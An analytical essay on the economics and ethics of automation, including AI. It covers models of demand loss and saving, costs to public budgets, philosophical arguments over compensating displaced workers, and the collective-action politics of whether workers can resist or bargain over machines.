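With k = 1, firms do best jointly by automating 35% of tasks. Four firms acting separately automate 61%, and a very large number automate 70%. A monopolist stops at 35% because it bears all of the lost sales itself.

At the joint optimum, automation raises profits by about 6% of the original wage bill. With four firms the increase is less than 3%, and with very many it is zero, even though the firms have replaced 70% of their workers. Foresight doesn't help, because a firm that holds back still loses sales when its rivals' workers lose their jobs. Each firm does better by automating, regardless of what the others do.

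### How well the trap fits a real economy

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that output stays the same and that prices fall until customers buy all of it. If total spending falls by 10%, so do prices, and anyone whose income hasn't changed can buy about 11% more. Much of what the firms lose is therefore a gain to these customers. The model's "optimum" leaves that gain out because it maximises the owners' combined profit. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let AI raise output, they acknowledge a version of this problem, that measuring welfare in money understates what people gain from lower prices. The waste would be clearer if prices were slow to fall, since firms would then produce less and dismiss more people.

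The results also depend heavily on ℓ. Displaced workers in the illustration lose 70% of their income, whereas the long-serving Pennsylvania workers lost about 25% in the long run. With that smaller loss, ℓ falls to 0.125 and the joint optimum rises to 57.5%, much closer to the 70% that many separate firms would choose. For a single industry, ℓ should be smaller still, because the illustration assumes that workers spend half their income on the industry's products, whereas a clerk might spend only 2% of hers on insurance. That assumption makes sense only if the "industry" is most of the economy, in which case the calculation also needs to include new jobs and investment elsewhere in the economy.

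Firms would automate too little, rather than too much, if displaced workers moved into better-paid work. Each layoff would then eventually increase spending, but most of the extra sales would go to other firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely given the record of past displacement. They are probably right in the short run, but workers who replace displaced colleagues in later years, or fill entirely new jobs, also spend their wages.

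Owners also spend some of their profits, although in the basic model they spend nothing on the industry's products. In an extension, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that owners would have to spend at least ℓ/s of each extra dollar (50 cents in the illustration) to make up for the lost sales. The researchers doubt that owners spend that much.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) offers some rough evidence. It cites a Federal Reserve estimate that an extra dollar of wealth raises spending by 0.8 cents among the top fifth of earners and 7.5 cents among everyone else. After accounting for who owns shares, Bayraktar puts the average at 1.6 cents. At a 5% return, a permanent $1 rise in annual profit adds $20 to share values. If the spending responses are yearly, this would raise spending by about 33 cents a year, which is less than the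 50 cents needed but would replace most of the lost demand.

Investment could fill more of the gap. In the model, the money firms spend on AI and its installation doesn't return as demand, although it is income for engineers, electricians and chipmakers. Lichtenberg reports Goldman's estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022, and that annual American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. Some of that money goes to foreign suppliers, and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished. But while the boom lasts, it counteracts any general shortage of demand.

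If layoffs reduced spending across a country, the central bank could also cut interest rates to encourage households and firms to borrow and spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't include monetary policy. It might not be enough if layoffs came very quickly or interest rates were already near zero, and it couldn't target a single town or restore a clerk's old pay.

The trap is therefore more plausible for a region with one main industry, or for a sudden wave of layoffs, than for the American economy of 2026. Total employment at the firms in the ADP sample grew by about 6% between late 2022 and mid-2026. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that displacement is not yet large enough for their effect to be easy to detect. They suggest looking for industries where mass layoffs coincide with falling profits, particularly industries with many small competitors.

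### A model with saving and investment

In Bayraktar's model, automation can make a country poorer without any shortage of demand. Prices adjust, households save, and their savings pay for new capital. Markets are incomplete in the sense that households can't insure themselves against moving from high-skilled to low-skilled work. Automation affects total consumption through what people earn, own and save.

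Bayraktar compares long-run outcomes under two sets of assumptions. In the adverse case, automation removes much low-skilled work, makes it harder for workers to move up to skilled jobs, and wears out existing equipment sooner. Consumption ends up 51% lower and output 22% lower than without automation. In the favourable case, automation raises productivity more, replaces less low-skilled work and makes little equipment obsolete. Consumption ends up 18% higher and output 44% higher.

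Neither case is a forecast, and Bayraktar describes the adverse one as a stress test. He has no direct evidence on how AI affects workers' chances of moving into skilled jobs, but his results depend heavily on what he assumes about it. With the other adverse assumptions and the amount of automation held fixed, consumption is 0.61 if moving up becomes harder, 0.89 if it stays as hard as before and 1.16 if it becomes easier, compared with 1.25 without automation.

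Bayraktar also places the United States close to the dividing line between the two cases, but that result relies on assumed figures. He supposes that for each dollar of AI profit, exposed workers lose 2.5 cents of pay and other workers gain 0.5 cents. Adding the 1.6 cents from owners' spending makes his index slightly negative. If other workers gained 0.9 cents instead, it would be positive.

Even in the favourable case, low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17% less than similar households would without automation. They lose pay and own too little to benefit much from higher profits. The country as a whole can therefore gain a lot while a particular group loses heavily, even when nobody in that group can identify the decision that caused the loss.

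### Costs to public budgets

When a worker's pay falls, the government bears part of the loss. If it taxes wages at 30%, a clerk whose pay drops from $60,000 to $40,000 pays $6,000 less tax a year, so she loses only $14,000 of the $20,000. The insurer's 500 clerks together pay $3 million a year less. The tax system thus gives each clerk a little insurance against pay cuts, which she couldn't buy herself.

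Tax on the higher profits brings some of the money back. The next table assumes the American federal rate of 21% and shows how the result depends on the share of its $20 million saving that the insurer passes on to customers.

| Price pass-through | Extra profit | Extra tax on profit | Lost tax on wages | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $4.2 million | $3 million | +$1.2 million |
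| Half | $10 million | $2.1 million | $3 million | −$0.9 million |
| Full | $0 | $0 | $3 million | −$3 million |

The government's budget is worst off when customers gain the most, because people don't pay income tax on what they save from cheaper insurance. These estimates are rough. They leave out taxes on dividends and on what customers buy with the money they save, and they don't count the lower premiums a government would pay if it buys insurance.

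Taxpayers lose far more when laid-off workers stay unemployed than when they take lower-paid jobs. If the clerks spend the first year out of work, the government loses all $9 million of the tax on their old wages. Benefits of $400 a week for 26 weeks would cost another $5.2 million. If the firm passes half of its saving on to customers, the budget is $12.1 million worse off that year, which is more than it would lose in 13 years if the clerks worked for lower pay.

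Lost tax can exceed the cost of benefits. At the Dutch firms that automated, benefits replaced only about €600 of the average long-serving worker's €4,000 loss. At a tax rate of 30%, the government would lose €1,200 in tax.

When firms never hire someone, almost the entire cost to the government may be lost tax. A school-leaver with no work record usually can't claim unemployment benefit, so her difficulty finding a job may add nothing to public spending. The government loses the tax she would have paid, but no budget records the reason. Neither Bayraktar nor Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas estimate these costs for AI.

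### Few losers or many

Public costs are almost always diffuse. If the insurer's decision costs the budget $0.9 million, split among 150 million taxpayers, each pays less than a cent a year. Lost sales are usually diffuse too, since 500 clerks scattered across a country buy from thousands of businesses. Both can become concentrated when a large employer cuts jobs in a small town, because the same few shops lose customers and the local council loses revenue.

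The loss from missing entry-level jobs looks negligible in total employment because it falls on so few people. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and just over half of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would amount to no more than about 1.2% of all jobs at these firms. But for someone who would otherwise have started a career in software or insurance, the loss could be as large as a dismissed clerk's, and it could last longer because she is only starting her working life.

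When firms shrink by not hiring, some of the people who lose most never receive a layoff notice, aren't included in counts of job cuts, and have no former colleagues to complain with. These losses weaken the claim that the people harmed by automation can be identified, but they do little to weaken the claim that automation seriously harms a minority.

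## Whether those who gain owe compensation to those who lose

One argument for compensating workers who lose from automation has four premises:

1. Automation makes society as a whole richer.
2. Particular people bear a cost for this.
3. They did not choose to bear it.
4. The people who gain could repay them and still be better off.

The argument's conclusion is that those who gain from automation owe compensation to those who lose. This follows only with a moral assumption, because being able to repay a loss doesn't create a duty to repay it. The assumption is that it is unfair to keep a gain that depended on someone else's unchosen loss, at least when repaying that loss would be cheap.

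Some premises of the argument for compensation may not hold. By one estimate for the United States, workers' lost rents (pay above what they could earn elsewhere) offset 60 to 90% of what firms saved by automating, so repaying those workers would have taken most of the gain. If losses exceed gains, the gains cannot cover full repayment, although the losers then have a stronger complaint because society as a whole gained nothing. Some workers may also have accepted the risk by taking an insecure job for its higher pay, but few people who became claims clerks in 1995 could have known what software would do 30 years later.

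### Ricardo, Bastiat and Mill

The English economist David Ricardo at first thought that machinery did workers no lasting harm. He reasoned that an employer who needed fewer people to make stockings would use the capital he saved to employ them making something else, and everyone would benefit from cheaper stockings. Ricardo added a chapter to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821 to explain why he had changed his mind.

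David Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to spend on wages. Each year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half of them build a machine instead. He ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But after taking his usual £2,000 he has only £5,500 left for wages, and he dismisses more than half of his workers. From then on, he needs to produce only £7,500 a year to cover wages and his usual profit, so his income stays the same even though output has halved.

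Ricardo therefore concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error". He still opposed discouraging machinery, because inventions usually spread gradually, cheaper goods would help capitalists save and eventually hire more people, and a country that rejected machines would drive its capital abroad. The chapter doesn't discuss compensation.

The French economist Frédéric Bastiat argued that the money a machine saves creates work elsewhere. In his 1850 pamphlet, translated in Liberty Fund's *What is Seen and What is Not Seen*, a man pays two workers a franc each until he invents a device that does half the work. Everybody sees him dismiss one of them, but few people notice that he now has a spare franc, which will pay for a worker somewhere else. When competition forces him to cut his price, his customers have the franc instead, and their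 spending creates the job.

But the dismissed worker may not get that job, or it may pay less than a franc for his skills. Bastiat thought public works were ruinous as a permanent way to create jobs, but accepted that they could help in a crisis or a severe winter, when they worked like insurance.

John Stuart Mill came closest to the modern case for compensation. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he expected machinery to benefit workers in the end, but held that governments had a duty to look after those whose livelihoods were sacrificed for the gain of other people and later generations. On this view, compensation, or at least help, is the state's responsibility rather than a debt that each gainer owes.

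### When gains outweigh losses

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The insurer's decision fails this test because 500 clerks each lose $20,000 a year. Almost any large economic change fails it too, since somebody nearly always loses.

The Kaldor–Hicks test is easier to pass because it requires only that the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. Nicholas Kaldor proposed the idea in 1939 during a dispute about Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept grain prices high. The economist Roy Harrod had argued that economists could say the public gained more than landlords lost only if they treated everyone affected as equal in some sense. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Kaldor replied that economists didn't need to compare people's well-being and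 could just ask whether the gainers were able to compensate the losers.

The insurer's decision passes the test because the gains of $20 million could cover the losses of $10 million. If each customer gave the clerks 50 cents of the $1 saving, and shareholders gave them 5 cents of the 10-cent gain per share, the clerks would be no worse off than before. Customers and shareholders would still gain, so the decision would become a Pareto improvement.

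The insurer passes the test even if nobody compensates the clerks and they each lose $20,000 a year. Passing it shows that there is enough money to compensate them, which is the argument's fourth premise, but not that they are owed it.

Collecting the money from those who gained may also be difficult. If the shareholders who gained from the insurer's announcement have since sold their shares, a charge on its later profits would fall on the buyers, who gained nothing from the announcement.

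Adding up dollars also treats $1 as equally valuable to everybody, although it usually matters more to a poorer person. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* recounts how Arthur Pigou and others used this difference to justify taxing the rich to help the poor, until Lionel Robbins objected that comparing one person's well-being with another's requires an ethical judgment. Counting every dollar equally, as the Kaldor–Hicks test does, is also an ethical judgment, even though the test seems to avoid making one.

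One alternative is to assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that a 10% rise is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. A clerk whose pay falls from $60,000 to $40,000 then loses

ln(60,000) − ln(40,000) ≈ 0.405

and 500 clerks lose about 203. If each customer earns $60,000, a $1 saving is worth 1/60,000, and 10 million customers gain 167 between them. If the shareholders' $10 million goes to people with incomes of $200,000, it adds another 50. The total gain is 217, only slightly more than the loss of 203, although in dollars it is twice as large. If the shareholders have incomes of $1 million, their gain falls to 10 and the insurer's decision does more harm than good.

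Some philosophers would give the clerks still more weight. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Matthew D. Adler*, reviews the legal scholar Matthew Adler's proposal to judge large public policies by a prioritarian measure, which gives more weight to gains in well-being for people who are worse off.

### Objections to compensation

Some economists and philosophers would object that the insurer hasn't harmed the clerks in the way a polluter harms its neighbours. If soot from a factory dirties a laundry's sheets, somebody has to wash them again and nobody gains from the extra work. If a cheaper laundry opens across the road, the first may lose just as much money, but its former customers gain what it loses. Economists call a loss that reaches people through market prices, as the clerks' loss does, a pecuniary externality. The insurer stops paying $60,000 for people who could earn $40,000 elsewhere, and customers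 and shareholders get the difference.

When markets work well, losses like this give no efficiency reason to restrain anyone, because other people gain what the losers lose. That conclusion is less clear when workers earn more than they could elsewhere or can't insure against the loss, and some economists would tax automation for this reason. But the clerks' complaint is about fairness, and the fact that customers gained what the clerks lost doesn't explain why the customers should keep it.

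The objection shows that a claim to compensation needs limits. If every loss through prices created a claim, a job applicant would owe something to the rivals she beat, and a baker who made better bread would owe the baker down the street. One could limit claims to people who lose a large part of their income, but then a claim would depend on how much someone has lost, whether or not software caused it.

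A related objection is that nobody owns a job. The insurer may end a clerk's contract just as she may resign, and she would owe it nothing if she left for better pay, even if replacing her was expensive. People in France argued over this in 1848. Liberty Fund's notes to Bastiat distinguish the freedom to work, which free-market economists defended, from the "right to a job" that socialists wanted. That year's constitution guaranteed the freedom to work but also promised public works for the unemployed.

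If nobody owns a job, the insurer is entitled to dismiss the clerks, but it doesn't follow that the clerks should bear the whole cost. Someone can need help after an illness without having had a right to stay healthy. The clerks' expectations don't settle the matter either. The legal economist Louis Kaplow (2003) argues in *Transition Policy* that people reasonably expect relief where governments usually give it and don't where governments don't, so their expectations can't show which policy is right.

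It is hard to explain why people who lose their jobs to automation should get more compensation than people who lose them because tastes changed. Suppose hats go out of fashion and a hatmaker's pay falls from $60,000 to $40,000. She had no more choice about it than a claims clerk who loses the same amount to automation. Former hat buyers have also gained, because they now spend their money on something they prefer. It would seem unfair to compensate the clerk and not the hatmaker. But helping both would remove the unfairness, so this is an objection to special treatment for workers who lose from automation, not to compensation in general.

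### Incentives to adapt

Compensation can also discourage people from avoiding losses. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, made this argument about changes in the law, such as tax reforms. He argued that leaving people to protect themselves through markets seems more efficient than government relief, as it usually is with other risks. In 2003 he gave the example of floods. If the government repays flood losses, people will build too much on flood-prone land, because they keep the benefits of building there while taxpayers bear the losses.

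Promising to compensate workers who lose their jobs to automation could lead people to choose less productive careers. Suppose a school-leaver can become an electrician and earn a secure $54,000 a year, or become a claims clerk, with equal chances of earning $60,000 or of losing the job to software and earning $40,000. She would earn $50,000 on average if she chose to be a clerk, so without compensation she has a good reason to become an electrician. If the government promises to make up any loss, she can count on $60,000 as a clerk and will probably choose that. If pay reflects what people produce, society loses an average of $4,000 a year as a result.

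The objection that compensation weakens people's reason to avoid occupations at risk of automation is much weaker for someone who chose her occupation decades ago, when nobody could foresee the risk. Paying her now can't change what she trained for, although it may affect what younger people choose if they expect the same treatment. Partial compensation would still leave them some reason to avoid those occupations.

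Kaplow's case against relief also relies on people being able to insure themselves. Adler, in *Legal Transitions* (2003), notes that failures in insurance markets might justify government compensation. Workers can rarely insure against a pay cut, so this exception could cover most of them. Kaplow himself points out that large companies with many shareholders can bear risk far more easily than individuals. He also warned in 2003 that readers had often ignored the qualifications in his earlier article, though he blamed some of the confusion on his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

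According to Kaplow, anyone who favours compensating losses should usually consider taxing unexpected gains too. The engineers and technicians whose pay rose when Danish factories bought robots did no more to deserve their gain than the welders did to deserve their loss. But taxing that gain might discourage people from training as engineers, much as compensation might discourage workers from leaving declining trades.

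### What the losers gained from earlier automation

Displaced workers have themselves benefited from other people's losses. A displaced claims clerk wears clothes that would cost far more if textile mills had never replaced workers with machines, and she paid nothing to the people who lost those jobs. Even after losing her own job, she may be better off over her lifetime than if nobody had ever automated anything. Adler thinks fairness should concern people's whole lives, and suggests that broader redistribution may be a better way to pursue it than compensating every loss separately.

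Earlier automation made clothes cheaper for the insurer's shareholders as well as its clerks. Because almost everyone benefited, those gains can't explain why the clerks should bear this loss and the shareholders shouldn't. Past gains would be a better reason to leave the loss with the clerks if everyone lost in turn. In practice, losses tend to fall more heavily on certain groups, such as older workers with job-specific skills. Even if everyone started with the same risk, some people would lose several times and others never would.

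### Named clerks and clerks drawn by lot

Suppose the insurer employs 5,000 equally good clerks and lays off 500 chosen by lot, instead of closing a department of 500. Before the draw, each clerk has a 10% chance of losing $20,000 a year, but the total loss is the same as if the department had closed.

| | 500 named clerks | 500 drawn from 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each clerk's chance of losing her job | 100% | 10% |
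| Expected loss per clerk, before the decision | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Actual loss per dismissed clerk | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total loss | $10 million | $10 million |

Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015) note in the essay collection *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* that people are more inclined to help victims they can identify. Whether such victims have a stronger claim is a separate question.

Much of the dispute takes place within contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains that, under this theory, an action is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and nobody can reasonably reject a principle that burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

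Contractualists disagree about how to measure a burden when nobody yet knows who will bear it. Some consider each person's prospects beforehand, so each clerk at risk can complain only of an expected loss of $2,000. Others consider the outcome. Since 500 people will certainly lose $20,000 each, they give those people's complaints full weight even though nobody can yet identify them.

Johann Frick defends judging by prospects with an example described in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018). A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg of each child. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Someone judging by results has to choose the first vaccine, because death is a worse burden than a paralysed leg.

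But anyone thinking only of a particular child would choose the second vaccine. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child on average and the first only 8. Frick argues that if we chose the second, we could truthfully tell every child that we had acted in that child's best interest. Scanlon originally judged such choices by their results but changed his position, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

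Rüger thinks Frick's view gives too much weight to what people happen to know. Another vaccine in the example would cure 999,000 children but do nothing for 1,000 whose genes make it ineffective. Frick rejects it if doctors know who those 1,000 are. Rüger supposes that the doctors have tested the children but a computer failure has erased the names. As far as anyone knows, each child again has a 99.9% chance of being cured, so Frick's view permits the vaccine, though the same children will die. By the same reasoning, the clerks' complaints would be weaker if the insurer lost the list of people it was about to dismiss.

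Otsuka (2015), in *Risking Life and Limb*, avoids this problem by discounting a complaint by the chance that somebody will suffer the harm, rather than by each person's own chance of suffering it. In the insurer's draw, it is certain that some people will lose their jobs, so their complaints are not discounted. On this view, a clerk who loses her job in the draw has as strong a claim as one whose department closes.

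Frick's example also differs from the clerks' situation because the risky vaccine gives every child a better prospect than the safe one does, while the draw gives every clerk a worse prospect than keeping her job. The benefit goes to customers and shareholders, so the insurer can't tell the clerks that it acted in their best interest.

### Paying for the risk or for the loss

Endörfer discusses cases like this, in which one group gains and another bears the risk. In one, ten million people live under flight paths but never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a severe injury from falling debris. Jeb, an Amish farmer, loses an arm. A compensation scheme could pay each injured person $500,000, which Endörfer assumes would fully make up for the injury. Or it could pay all ten million people 50 cents each in advance and give the injured nothing more.

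Both schemes have an expected value of 50 cents per person. Someone who judges them only by expected value has no reason to prefer either, and would choose the advance payment if it rose to $1. Endörfer considers it callous to tell Jeb that he has already been paid.

Contractualists who judge by prospects could reply that other people still have a duty to help Jeb. Endörfer thinks this leaves them with a dilemma. If the duty is generous enough to make up for Jeb's injury, then judging by results would permit air travel too, and judging by prospects would lose its main advantage, which is that it forbids less. If the duty covers only emergency care, Jeb still bears most of the loss.

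The insurer could similarly pay all 5,000 clerks an extra $2,000 a year, or pay the 500 who lose their jobs $20,000 a year each. Paying everyone in advance seems less callous here, because a pay cut is much less serious than losing an arm, and people often accept insecure work for higher wages. But it may cost more. By the logarithmic measure, a clerk on $60,000 would need about $2,370 a year to make up for a 10% risk of earning $20,000 less. Paying that to all 5,000 would cost $11.8 million a year, compared with $10 million for paying only those who lose their jobs.

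When nobody can identify the losers, the only option may be to compensate everyone who was at risk of losing. A government could give $2,000 a year, perhaps as training, to each of the 400 school-leavers who applied to the insurer after it cut its hiring. This would cost $800,000 a year, the same as fully repaying the 40 who each lost $20,000 a year. But those 40 would recover only a tenth of their loss, and the rest of the money would go to the 360 applicants who had lost nothing.

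Some philosophers give identified people priority. Zameska, in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that only actual people can have reasons to reject a principle, so positions that somebody definitely occupies should take priority over positions that may turn out to be empty. This argument doesn't obviously favour the named clerks over those drawn by lot, since 500 actual people will lose either way. It might favour both groups over someone who may or may not want a clerical job in 2045.

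*How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue* (2015), a chapter in the collection on identified lives, suggests that solidarity is a more promising reason than contractualism for putting identified people first. People in a town might feel a special obligation to clerks who have worked there for years, but that feeling could lead them to neglect the school-leavers, who have lost as much.

### Whether many small gains can outweigh one large loss

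Contractualists also disagree with utilitarians about whether to add up different people's gains. Rüger gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A contractualist would save Ann however many people would have headaches, because no single person's headache compares with her death. A utilitarian, who tries to produce the greatest total well-being, would let her die if there were enough headaches.

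Each customer forgoes $1 if the insurer keeps its clerks, and each clerk loses $20,000 if it dismisses them. If we compare people one at a time, the clerks have by far the stronger complaint, whether there are 10 million customers or 10 billion. A family that owns a tenth of the company is a harder case because it would forgo $1 million a year, 50 times what a clerk would lose. But if the family's income is already $10 million, it would miss out on a 10% rise, whereas the clerk's pay would fall by a third.

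A rule against adding up different people's gains could forbid almost everything. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?*, argues that ordinary activities always impose some risk of harm, and that any workable rule must sometimes let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one. Tomi Francis discusses a compromise called partial aggregation, under which many fairly serious harms can outweigh a more serious one, but no number of trivial harms can.

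Under that compromise, the answer may depend on whether one judges each decision separately. A $1 saving is trivial, but if 1,000 firms made similar decisions, each of the 10 million customers would gain $1,000 a year and 500,000 clerks would lose $20,000 each. The ratio of total gains to total losses would be the same, but $1,000 a year isn't trivial to most people. A rule that blocked every decision that saved customers only $1 would therefore cost each of them $1,000 a year.

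Scanlon's theory applies to general principles, so it makes more sense to ask whether firms may automate at all than whether one insurer may. A ban on automation would deprive nearly everyone of cheaper goods and future improvements. But a clerk who accepts that firms may automate can still reject a principle that lets them automate without compensating the workers they replace, if compensating her would cost each customer 50 cents and shareholders 5 cents a share.

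A utilitarian could agree with her. By the logarithmic measure, the insurer's decision raises total well-being by about 14 if the clerks get nothing and by about 108 if the gainers repay them in full. Those figures leave out the cost of collecting the money and any effect on people's willingness to adapt, which could justify paying less than the full $20,000. The two theories are more likely to conflict when compensation can't reach the losers, as with the school-leavers. A utilitarian could accept their losses if other people gained enough in total, but a contractualist would still have to justify the decision to each of them.

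## When workers can block automation or bargain over it

The insurer's clerks might win compensation, whether or not anyone owes it to them, if they can make replacing them costly enough. Five hundred people who each stand to lose $20,000 a year should prevail over customers who each stand to gain $1. Some workers have won large payments for accepting machines, while others have won only a delay or nothing. The result seems to depend more on whether the firm needs the workers' cooperation, or somebody else's permission, to go ahead than on how much the workers stand to lose.

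### Why small groups should win

The usual explanation of why small groups beat large ones comes from the economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign stops the software, every clerk keeps her pay, including those who did nothing to help. Each clerk therefore has a reason to leave the work to the others, which economists call free riding. She will pay for the campaign herself only if her own share of the group's gain exceeds the cost:

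F × V > C

Here V is the gain to the whole group, F is one member's share of it and C is the cost. For the clerks, V is $10 million a year and F is 1/500, so F × V is $20,000. If a lawyer could stop the layoffs for a year for $15,000, any one clerk would gain by paying the whole fee. The customers also have $10 million a year at stake, but each customer's share is only $1, so none of them would spend $15,000 to protect it.

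Most campaigns cost more than one clerk would pay. If this one costs $1 million, the clerks would come out far ahead by paying $2,000 each, but each would gain even more if the others paid. Contributing time raises the same problem. Suppose a day on a picket line costs a clerk $230 in pay and raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. She has $100,000 at stake over five years, so her day of picketing is worth only $100 to her.

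Olson concluded that self-interested people in a large group won't act for their common interest unless somebody compels them or rewards them individually. The political economist Elinor Ostrom notes that this became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The thesis applies to the clerks as well as the customers, because even 500 people are too many for each to notice the effect of her own contribution.

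Unions get round the free-rider problem by collecting dues and offering members something they can't get otherwise. Olson called this the by-product theory, in which an organisation sells its members a service and spends the surplus on lobbying, according to Econlib. A union that already negotiates pay and runs a pension plan can fight a layoff at little extra cost, whereas clerks without a union have to organise first.

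A small group can often rely on its largest member to pay for something that benefits everyone in it. Olson (2008), in the encyclopedia entry *collective action*, calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The family that owns a tenth of the insurer gains $1 million a year from the software, so it would willingly pay $500,000 to defeat a ban, and the other shareholders would get 90% of the benefit for nothing. The insurer is in an even stronger position because it has a single management and $20 million a year at stake. By Olson's reasoning, it should beat the clerks for much the same reasons that the clerks should beat the customers.

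### Where automation fits in Wilson's table

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or many. He sketched the idea in *Political Organizations* and developed it in a volume he edited in 1980, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. The names of the four kinds of politics below follow Stanford course slides, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), and the examples apply them to the insurer.

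| | A few people gain | Many people gain a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people lose** | Interest-group politics: clerks lose, a family of shareholders gains | Entrepreneurial politics: clerks lose, customers gain |
| **Many people lose a little** | Client politics: future applicants lose a small chance of a job, the family gains | Majoritarian politics: future applicants lose, customers gain |

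In entrepreneurial politics, a change imposes large losses on a few people and spreads its gains over many, so it has little chance unless a politician or campaigner takes up the cause of those who would benefit. Firms automate more often than this pattern alone would suggest, because a firm such as the insurer can buy the software itself without anyone organising its customers. If the insurer keeps much of the saving, its own concentrated interest is opposed to that of the workers. It faces almost no organised opposition when it leaves posts empty instead of dismissing people.

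A law against claims software would also be client politics, this time in the clerks' favour and at the customers' expense.

### Why dismissed workers rarely organise

Most American workers have no union, and a firm can announce layoffs on the day they take effect. When an insurer lays off its claims clerks this way, they lose their workplace, their contact with one another and their ability to strike. Even an earlier strike would put little pressure on the insurer once the software works, because the insurer wants to process claims without the clerks anyway.

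Workers may also not know which of them will lose their jobs. Suppose the insurer plans to dismiss 500 of its 5,000 clerks, and a two-week strike has a one-in-four chance of preventing the dismissals but costs each striker about $2,300 in pay. A clerk who knows she is on the list can expect to gain $5,000 a year by striking, enough to recover her lost pay within six months. If the insurer has not chosen the 500, each clerk can expect to gain only $500 a year, and recovering the lost pay takes more than four years.

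In a vote, uncertainty can have the opposite effect. If the union ballots all 5,000 clerks once they know who will be laid off, the 4,500 who are staying could accept the layoffs in return for a raise of $100 each, which would cost the insurer $450,000 a year. If nobody knows the names, each clerk has a 10% chance of losing $20,000 and will want a raise of more than $2,200, which would cost the insurer over $10 million. These figures assume that clerks vote only in their own interest, but many would probably refuse to accept their colleagues' layoffs for $100.

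### How uncertainty can block a change or help it through

Uncertainty can lead a majority to reject a change that would benefit most of them. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed this for trade reform, but the reasoning also works for automation. Of 100 voters, 40 know they will gain 0.2 each. Among the other 60, 20 will gain 0.2 and 40 will lose 0.2, but nobody knows which. Each of the 60 therefore expects

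(20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) / 60 = −0.067

All 60 vote no and the reform fails, even though 60 people would have gained from it and the total gains of 12 would have exceeded the total losses of 8. Nobody in the example misjudges the totals or is unusually cautious.

The gainers could promise to repay the losers and still keep a total of 4. But after the vote the 60 gainers would be a majority and could cancel the payments, so the uncertain voters have good reason to doubt the promise. Payment in advance or a legally enforceable contract would be more convincing.

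Fernandez and Rodrik also give an example in which uncertainty wins support for a reform that most people lose from. Ten voters know they will gain 0.3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, so each expects

(20 × 0.3 − 70 × 0.067) / 90 = 0.015

Everyone votes yes, and 70 of the 100 end up worse off. Office workers could be in a similar position if they expect AI to make a few of them much better paid but don't know which ones. They may all cooperate for a small chance of a large gain, even if most of them lose.

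According to Fernandez and Rodrik, uncertainty on balance favours leaving things as they are. Voters can repeal a bad reform once they find out who lost from it, but they learn nothing about a good reform they rejected. In *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment, Antonio Ciccone points out that repeal is less likely than this suggests, because once a reform passes, people move into the activities that benefit from it. They then vote to keep it, even if they would have opposed it had they known the outcome in advance.

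Automation is probably even harder to reverse than a trade reform, because staff who have learned to run the software will want to keep it and the dismissed clerks no longer have a vote in the workplace. If uncertainty keeps clerks from resisting at the start, they may not be able to resist later.

### Four disputes over machines

The cases below differ in how far workers could stop production, and in whether the firms needed a government's permission.

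| | Stakes for the workers | Organisation | Power to stop production | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–16 | A skilled trade and its pay | Secret local groups, since unions were illegal | Could break machines but not strike legally | Government suppressed them and machinery spread |
| West Coast docks, 1960 | Hours and earnings | One union for the coast | Could close the ports | Employers gained control of methods and paid into a fund |
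| East Coast docks, 2024–25 | Jobs whose top rate was $39 an hour | One union from Boston to Texas | Closed about three dozen ports for three days | 62% raise and limits on automation |
| New York robotaxis, 2026 | Drivers' future livelihoods | Drivers' alliance with support from legislators | Could not stop the cars, but the company needed state permission | Governor withdrew the proposal |

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines, first in Nottinghamshire and later in Yorkshire and Lancashire. Nottinghamshire's stocking knitters had used knitting frames for generations, and mainly objected to employers who used them to make shoddy goods for low pay. The Yorkshire croppers, skilled workers who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, had more to fear from the technology itself, because shearing frames did the same work with far less labour.

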